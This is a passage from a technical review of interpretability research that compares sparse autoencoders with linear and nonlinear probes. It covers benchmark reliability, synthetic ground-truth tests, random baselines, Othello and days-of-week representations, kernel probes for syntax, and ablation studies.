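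A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on several kinds of evidence, including known faults of autoencoders and the scarcity of successful applications. They added that if the case for autoencoders is that they are useful, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A clear gap suggests either that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, which is close to Marks's point, or that the autoencoder failed to find it. Smith and colleagues also say in their report that they are no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a dense probe on new data.

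Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that probing is a proxy for usefulness and that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little. They present their study as one data point, not a general case against autoencoders. Marks accepts tests in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. The experiment in which o1 ranked the latents was close to such a test, and the ranking helped only modestly.

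A feature can also be linearly readable without having its own latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network that analyses signals from a particle detector. A linear probe on all 256 coordinates predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property.

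A more recent reply accepts that latents do badly and looks for the cause. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that interference between features can make a linear probe fail on new combinations of them. An autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear, but it applies one fixed formula that it learned from familiar combinations. The alternative is to search for the best latents separately for each activation $h$, given a matrix $A$ of feature directions:

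$$\min_z \; \tfrac12 \lVert h - Az \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

On synthetic data with known features, this search recovered the features almost perfectly when it used their true directions, even for new combinations. It did not close the gap when it used the directions an autoencoder had learned, many of which were badly wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is learning the directions, and that the poor results for latents are not evidence against superposition.

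They also tried the search on language models, using directions learned by other methods. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the search was the only method trained without labels that gave probes better inputs than the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat standard autoencoders on all eight datasets, but this is an easier test because ordinary probes usually beat those autoencoders too.

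## Checking the sparse-probing score on synthetic data and random baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to build probes, but researchers who design autoencoders use sparse probes to grade them. If a probe on a single latent can tell French text from other text, the autoencoder has apparently given French its own latent without seeing any labels. A design that raises the average accuracy over many such features looks like an improvement. That conclusion depends on whether the score is repeatable and rises with the autoencoder's quality, and researchers tested both in 2026.

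### Two versions of the score

The standard source of the score is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests. For each feature, the suite trains a probe on the $k$ latents with the largest difference of class means and records its test accuracy. *SAEBench* reports results for $k=1$, 2 and 5 but focuses on $k=1$, because researchers would ideally like one latent per feature. The original version has five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

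The suite's second version uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets and their L1-penalized probes. According to the *SAE Bench* documentation, scoring one autoencoder takes about three minutes with the original version and five with the larger one, so running time is little reason to prefer the original.

### Repeating the score on one autoencoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin ran both versions five times on a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any difference in the results was noise in the score.

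Suppose someone scores two equally good autoencoders once each. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. To be reliable at the 95% level, a difference has to exceed

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The cutoff $t_{0.025,\,4}$ from Student's t-distribution is about 2.78. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

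| Version | Latents per probe | Average accuracy | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

With one latent per probe, an improvement of two percentage points could easily be due to chance on 5 datasets but not on 113. These thresholds are rules of thumb. On a smaller autoencoder for the same layer, the 5-dataset score varied less than half as much, which would lower the threshold to about 0.016. The thresholds also account only for noise in scoring, not for variation between training runs. Retraining the same design from a different random start gives a different autoencoder, which may be better or worse by chance.

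### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Chanin next scored autoencoders at many points during their training. Four of them differed widely, covering two designs with either 50 or 100 latents active at a time. Both versions of the score rose steadily as training went on, as a measure of quality should. Scores on two other tests in the suite fell at some settings, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin then divided the spread between the four autoencoders by the jitter between snapshots. This ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for the 113-dataset version, depending on $k$. It was 2.8 to 4.2 for the 5-dataset version and 14.2 for the error in rebuilding activations.

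Researchers usually compare designs that are much more alike. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups can also rebuild the activation by themselves. The variants differed only in how many group sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds, then split the variation in the scores by source:

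| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| 5 datasets, 5 latents | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| 113 datasets, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 113 datasets, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Error in rebuilding activations | 39% | 0% | 61% |

When Chanin simulated scores made of pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The 113-dataset version therefore detected a real difference between variants, but about three quarters of the variation in its scores still came from other sources. On that version, the same variant scored highest for all three seeds with five latents per probe, but a different one did each time with 16. The 5-dataset version with one latent also had a different winner for each seed, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner mostly by luck.

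Averaging over more datasets reduces noise, but it can't enlarge a small difference between autoencoders. The four variants may be about equally good, and nobody can check how different they really are on a language model. Some of the variation between snapshots is improvement during training, so the table somewhat understates how well the scores work.

### Generating activations with known features

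A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin points out that an arbitrary calculation on the latents would give the same result every time. To test whether a score tracks an autoencoder's true quality, researchers need autoencoders whose quality they already know, which requires knowing the features in the activations. Nobody has a list of these features for language models, so researchers generate synthetic activations.

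Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a standard recipe with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each feature, and adjust the directions slightly to reduce their overlap. On average, the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour is then about 0.15.
2. Decide which features are active. Draw a list of mildly correlated, normally distributed numbers $g_i$, and switch feature $i$ on if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$. This happens with probability $p_i$, which ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.
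3. Impose a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
4. Draw a strength $c_i$ for each active feature, typically around 4 or 5 before scaling by the strength of its parent, and add everything up:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

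where $b$ is a fixed vector. About 34 features are active in a typical activation.

The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly for these activations but may hold only approximately in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. For the same reason, a score that works on these data could still mislead on a language model.

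The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models also have more features than any autoencoder has latents. One measure of its true quality is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096} \big|\,w_j \cdot d_{m(j)}\big|$$

Here $w_j$ is the unit-length direction that latent $j$ contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. The function $m$ pairs every latent with a different true feature so that the total is as large as possible. Perfect recovery gives 1, and random directions would give about 0.15. An F1 score also measures how well each latent works as a detector for its best-matching feature, based on whether the two are active together.

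### How closely the score follows the truth

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each of 92 probing tasks asked whether a certain feature was active, or a logical combination of two or three. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so tasks about rarer ones served as a negative control. The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and MCC, which is 1 if they put the autoencoders in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

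| Task | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The sparse-probing score correlates moderately to strongly with the ground truth where it should, and much less in the controls. Another test in the suite, which removes unwanted associations from a classifier, did worse: it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This fault would have been hard to notice if the true features were unknown.

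Agreement with F1 was weaker, at 0.31 for one common feature with $k=1$ and −0.22 with $k=16$. A probe learns its own threshold, so it can do well with a latent that is active too often, whereas every false positive lowers F1.

The value in the first row drops to 0.49 because the task is too easy with 16 latents. Nearly all the trained autoencoders let the probe exceed 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can't distinguish the better autoencoders. Any easy datasets among the 113 would have the same problem, which may be another reason that similar autoencoders get such similar scores.

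The negative control also failed on some variants of the synthetic data. The correlation for one rare feature rose to 0.73 when features were active 1.5 times as often, and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Chanin suggests the probe could then detect a rare feature through latents for related ones. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has a latent for the feature. The synthetic tasks also test only the scoring method, not whether 5 or 113 real datasets are a fair sample of a language model's features.

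Chanin also damaged a real Gemma autoencoder on purpose and scored it again with five latents per probe, on a reduced set of tasks:

| Autoencoder | 5-dataset version | 113-dataset version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Rebuilding directions shuffled among the latents | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random weights, same number of latents active | 0.744 | 0.745 |

Shuffling the directions ruins the rebuilt activation but leaves the score unchanged, because a probe uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. MCC, however, is calculated from the directions, so the correlations in the synthetic experiment must depend on training having matched the encoder to the directions. The random autoencoder scored clearly lower than the trained one, but it still beat guessing, which would score about 0.5, by about two thirds as much as the trained one did.

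### Partly random autoencoders

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed baselines that keep part of an autoencoder random while the rest trains as usual:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions that rebuild the activation | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Those directions, to within 37 degrees of their random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
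| Frozen encoder | The weights that compute each latent | The activation thresholds and the rebuilding directions |

An angle of 37 degrees is small in 2,304 dimensions, where almost all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of 73,728 latents could reach a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$.

They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, then scored them on the original 5 datasets. These are the accuracies with five latents per probe for one of their designs:

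| Model and layer | Fully trained | Best baseline | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.798 |

With a second design included, the best baseline scored 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained autoencoder. Those percentages understate the gap because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. As a share of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, the gap is 7% to 18%.

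With one latent per probe, the trained autoencoder was significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong for sparse probing. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of random latents than freezing the decoder, because a probe depends only on the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Across both designs, the frozen encoder scored about 8 to 12 percentage points below the trained autoencoder. Its score of 0.731 on layer 12 of Gemma is close to the 0.744 that Chanin found for random weights at the same layer.

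### What a near-tie means for single latents

Random latents still do much better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will line up with any feature by chance. How well the best random latent does depends on how many dimensions the activations vary in. In the earlier example of French text, the best of 2,048 coordinates after a random rotation gave an accuracy of about 56%. Searching through 73,728 random directions would raise that only to about 58%. But if the activations varied in just 50 dimensions, the best random direction would give an accuracy of almost 90%.

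Real activations are somewhere in between, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. In one design, frozen decoders explained 57% of the variance in Gemma's layer 12 activations when the researchers drew the random directions to match this pattern, and 43% when they drew them evenly from all directions.

These results mean that claims about single latents need stronger evidence. If a researcher searches a trained autoencoder and finds a latent that predicts a feature with 70% accuracy, this is weak evidence that the autoencoder discovered the feature, because a search of random latents might have found one almost as good. On layer 12 of Gemma, the best single latents averaged 0.721 in the trained autoencoder, 0.692 with a frozen decoder and 0.638 with a frozen encoder. For a fair comparison, the researcher would search a random autoencoder of the same size for the same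 feature, using the same selection rule. A latent that predicts the feature much better than the best random one is a better candidate, but the researcher would still have to check what else activates it.

Trained latents may still be meaningful despite a near-tie on average, because a few excellent ones, like the latent for "living room" in English text, would barely change an average over many features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of autoencoders.

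However, their own synthetic experiment gives some reason for pessimism. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with a few common features and many rare ones. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The features were more crowded than in SynthSAEBench, since each of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an overlap of 0.15 corresponds to about a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model actually has.

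### New designs on both versions

In *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026), Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow introduced an autoencoder that learns a linear transformation of the activations together with its latents. It beat existing autoencoders on SAEBench's original tasks, which they count as 36 tasks from eight datasets, at both layers of Gemma-2-2B they tested. On the 113 datasets, it improved on them only marginally. In one comparison between larger autoencoders, a Matryoshka autoencoder did better.

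Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier finding that latents offer little advantage on a broad range of tasks. Pooling may also have contributed, because on the original tasks they averaged each latent over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used the last token. The design might therefore help most with features spread across a passage. Either way, testing on only the original tasks would have overestimated the improvement.

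Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, found a clearer gain. Their design, BeFOND, has no encoder and instead adjusts all the latents together over several rounds, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to represent the same part of an activation. With one latent per probe and 524,288 latents to choose from, it averaged 0.789 on the 113 datasets, compared with 0.774 for the next-best design. The difference is nearly four times Chanin's threshold, and scores varied by about 0.002 between training runs. BeFOND also recovered the known features in SynthSAEBench better than the other designs.

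That agreement is encouraging, since a real improvement should appear in both tests. The evidence is not fully independent, because Chanin is an author of BeFOND, SynthSAEBench and the audit. Vafaii and colleagues also report that the differences were smaller with five latents per probe, and that rankings by AUC and F1 changed with the size of the autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several seeds. Neither October paper includes these baselines in its main comparisons, so it isn't clear how close a partly random version of either design could come to its score.

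## Comparing linear with nonlinear probes

Activations may contain a feature even if a linear probe fails to find it, so researchers often train a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, on the same activations. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is there, but it is harder than with a linear probe to tell whether the model computed the feature or the probe computed it from other features.

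### Exclusive-or

The simplest case is exclusive-or, the earlier example in which the label is yes when one of two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, is 1 and the other is 0. A linear probe that outputs yes when $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$ is positive would need

$$b<0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, while adding the outer two gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$, so no weights and bias can satisfy all four. A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. If the cases are equally common, logistic regression gets fewer than three right, because its cross-entropy is lowest when its weights and bias are all zero, which gives every case a probability of 0.5.

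Adding the product $z_1z_2$ as a third coordinate lets a linear probe always detect when exactly one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is active, because $z_1+z_2-2z_1z_2$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A neural probe can learn an equivalent coordinate in its hidden layer.

A nonlinear probe can read a combination of two features even if the model stores the two features and never combines them. Four yes-or-no features have 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions. A linear probe on the four features can read only 1,882 of these, while a flexible enough nonlinear probe could learn any of them, but that wouldn't show that the model had computed them all.

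### The Othello model

The best-known dispute over a nonlinear probe concerns the game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

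Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Neural, two layers | 25.4% | 1.7% |

"Emergent World Representations" concluded that its Othello model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. The nonlinear probe did poorly on an untrained network, which seemed to rule out that the probe was computing the board state itself.

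They also tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the neural probe's prediction for a chosen square changed, for example from black to white. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted wrong and missing moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

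Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, ran the relabelling experiment described earlier, which labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. Their linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at its best layer. When discs were labelled by colour, a linear probe was right 75.0% of the time and a neural probe 98.7%.

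A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Current player's disc | Black | White |
| Opponent's disc | White | Black |

The colour is the exclusive-or of the owner and the turn, so a linear probe can't recover it even if it can read both. This also explains why the linear probes did so badly. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% to 80% that linear probes reached in the two studies.

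The comparison with an untrained network therefore showed only that training had made some information about the board available. That information could have been the owner of each disc, from which the nonlinear probe computed the colour.

Nanda and colleagues tested their directions with a simpler edit. To change a disc's owner, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each of several layers:

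| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on the neural probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods flipped discs about equally well, and changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model stores the information in the probe's terms. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is better evidence for the new labels.

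The board explains only part of the model's play. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few empty squares are left. But editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Later studies extended the result to other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even in a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence that larger models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, learn the layout of the board.

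Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. But a researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find some that a linear probe can read, so a new label needs support from other evidence.

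### Days of the week on a circle

Relabelling doesn't help if the model uses several dimensions for one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. An idealized version puts day $j$, counting from 0 to 6, at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi j/7),\ \sin(2\pi j/7)\big)$$

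A linear probe can identify each day from these points. Along Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same threshold works for each other day along its own direction. But you can't tell the order of the days from the accuracy of these seven probes, because it would be the same if the days were in a random order around the circle, or if each had its own perpendicular direction.

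Engels and colleagues found the circle without using day labels. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for groups that didn't split into simpler features. A place's location splits into latitude and longitude if these vary independently. Dog breeds also split, because only one is present at a time. A circle doesn't split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

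Engels and colleagues read a position on the circle with a "circular probe", a linear regression that predicts the cosine and sine together. This kind of probe can succeed too easily, because with thousands of coordinates a linear map can usually place the seven days' clusters of activations on a circle in any order, including a wrong one. To limit overfitting, they used only the five main directions of variation. Most arrangements of seven days can't fit exactly in five directions. They describe the circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of having a single direction.

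They then tested whether the models use the circle to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have the circle and still be unable to do this calculation.

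Positions between the days on the circle seem to have little meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. When a prompt asked for a time of day, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven yes-or-no probes would therefore miss the order of the days but probably not much else,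 whereas a circular probe can output positions that don't correspond to any of the model's states.

Linear probes fail altogether on some other shapes. Lee and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others, who found that some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. No straight line can separate a ring from a smaller ring inside it. As with exclusive-or, adding one coordinate makes linear separation possible, in this case the squared distance from the center.

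### A kernel probe for syntax

A kernel is a way to use many such added coordinates without calculating them individually. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, used kernels to extend a probe for grammatical structure by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning. The original probe learns a matrix $B$ for which the distance between two words' activations,

$$D_{ij} = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert$$

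is close to the number of steps between the words in the sentence's syntax tree. A standard algorithm then turns the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the shortest possible total length.

White and colleagues replaced this distance with one based on the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$D^{\text{RBF}}_{ij} = \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\!\big(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

The matrix $B$ has the same number of weights as before, so the new probe can't win just by being larger. They compared the two on a multilingual version of BERT, scoring the share of tree connections each probe got right and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

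| Language | Connections, linear | Connections, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe got more connections right in all six languages, and White and colleagues infer that BERT stores at least some syntax nonlinearly. But the improvement must come from how the probes were trained. For any given $B$, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance does, so both probes would rank the pairs of words identically and produce the same tree. The linear probe would therefore have matched the RBF probe's scores if it had used the matrix that the RBF probe learned.

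Training may have differed because the formula limits the RBF distance to at most $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, so it can match a distance of one step between words but not two or more. White and colleagues note that this makes the probe focus on nearby words, which helps it find direct connections but not rank long distances.

They also tried a polynomial kernel, which is a better test of nonlinear structure. It adds products of coordinates, like the one that solves exclusive-or, and can rank pairs of words differently from the linear probe. It improved both scores in English and Tamil but lowered both in the other four languages. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the probes' design and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT.

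### The layer depends on the reader

Researchers often use probes to find the layer where a model computes something, but the layer they find can depend on the type of probe. On Li and colleagues' colour labels, the linear probe did best after layer 3 and the nonlinear probe after layer 7. The linear result would suggest that information about the board decreases through most of the network, while the nonlinear result would suggest that it keeps increasing.

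The same can happen with two linear methods. The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an earlier layer's activation, as if the model had stopped there. It can miss information in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant steps only in layers 9 to 11, but adding a learned linear map before the unembedding revealed them from layer 3. In Gemma-2-9B, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that a trained linear probe usually detected answers to analogy questions at earlier layers than the logit lens did.

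The layer where a probe performs best also depends on how token activations are pooled. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets. Probes on the average of all tokens peaked in early layers in 61.1% of runs, while probes on a special classification token peaked in late layers in 66.8%.

A probe can also do so well at every layer that it doesn't help locate a feature. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to tell two tasks apart in Chameleon-7B, an image and text model. A probe on all 4,096 coordinates did equally well at every layer because the tasks used different words. A probe limited to one fixed direction was informative mainly in layers 0 to 15. Edits along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5, which is in this range, but the probe didn't single out that layer.

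*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) concludes that the layer where a feature first appears depends on what the readout used can recover, and doesn't show when the information arose. It also advises against simply reporting the layer with the highest score, because that score is partly luck.

Some layer profiles depend less on the choice of readout method. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) looked for intermediate results of calculations in DeepSeek V3, using the logit lens and a lens that also accounts for the effect of later layers. Both lenses worked best at the same layers and tokens, and their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

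Interventions can also help show whether a result depends only on the choice of probe. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, averaged the activations of questions that got the same answer, such as "Argentina", and checked how often a new question's activation was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. This method has linear boundaries but doesn't train any weights to tell the answers apart, so a trained probe might have separated them at an earlier layer. However, the effect of editing activations also changed around the jump. In each of four models, moving a wrongly answered question's activation to the right answer's average corrected at most 1% of mistakes before the jump, but 83% to 97% late in the network. The jump therefore seems to reflect a change in the model as well as how the activations were read.

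### The choice of probe

One argument for linear probes is that the rest of the network can easily use the information they find, as *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) argues. This is consistent with how neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums of their inputs. Linear probes also tend to memorize less than large neural probes, and they provide a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations, as in the Othello edits.

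Pimentel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a weak probe underestimates the information in an activation. White and colleagues add that models have no obvious reason to store everything linearly, since a model's later steps aren't linear. For example, attention weights tokens by the exponential of a product of two activations, which closely resembles the RBF kernel when the vectors it compares have equal lengths. A feature that suits such a kernel could therefore be easy for attention to use. This argument is weakened by the fact that their activations came from BERT's last layer, whose output doesn't go to another attention layer. They reply that each layer only adds to the previous one, so the last layer should resemble earlier ones.

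It can be hard to tell whether a probe is linear. A probe called MASC has a simple geometric description, but *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* proves that its decision boundary is quadratic. Quadratic boundaries can solve exclusive-or, which linear boundaries cannot.

The choice often makes little difference in practice. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed for students' misconceptions, and its neural probe scored lower than its linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. One of the datasets had only 565 examples, so the neural probe may have overfitted. Agarwal found that when linear probes scored near chance on a feature, neural probes did too, in all three models.

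Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, had more reason to expect linear and nonlinear probes to differ. Their models read descriptions of someone turning several times. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn more than 99% of the time in most layers, but did much worse at identifying which way the person ended up facing. The final orientation depends on the sum of the turns, which resets after a full circle, so the models could have stored it nonlinearly. But neural probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary tests, which makes the linear probes' poor results more informative.

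Neural probes sometimes outperform linear ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models rely on their written reasoning. Linear and neural probes were both about 80% accurate at detecting when a model bypassed that reasoning, but the neural probe did about seven points better on a task with three classes.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear and nonlinear probes because researchers disagree on how complex a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts with the best linear decoder and adds increasingly large neural corrections, with decoders trained on shuffled targets as a control.

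A nonlinear probe should be compared with the best linear decoder. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts the logit lens's accuracy from that of a neural probe and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the gap would also be large if the information were linearly readable in directions that the unembedding doesn't use. Distinguishing these cases requires a trained linear probe.

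*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has a similar gap in its comparison of methods for recovering a model's answer across 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens succeeded in 61, a version that rescales and shifts each coordinate succeeded in one more, and a neural probe succeeded in another five. A full linear probe might also have worked in those five, so they may not require a nonlinear one. Every method failed in the last five, but adding a vector to the activations could still make the model perform the task. The vector may specify the task, with later layers computing the answer. In that case, the probed activations would not yet contain the answer.

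## Removing or changing a readable feature to see whether the model uses it

A probe can't show by itself that a model uses a feature, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a network's inputs are two independent coin tosses, $a$ and $b$, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$. The network copies both into its activation but computes its output from only one of them:

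$$h = (a, b), \qquad y = 3h_1 + 0\,h_2$$

A linear probe with weights $(0,1)$ predicts $b$ perfectly on new examples. But setting $h_2$ to zero never changes $y$, while setting $h_1$ to zero always does.

Transformers are likely to carry unused information, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found an example in BERT. The model had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". At every layer, linear probes could tell almost perfectly from the subject's activation whether the subject was singular or plural. Removing this information from the subject's activation made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often, but only up to layer 8 of 12. By then the model had passed the information to the verb's position, where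 removing it increased errors only in the last few layers. After layer 8, the information was still readable at the subject's position, but BERT no longer needed it there.

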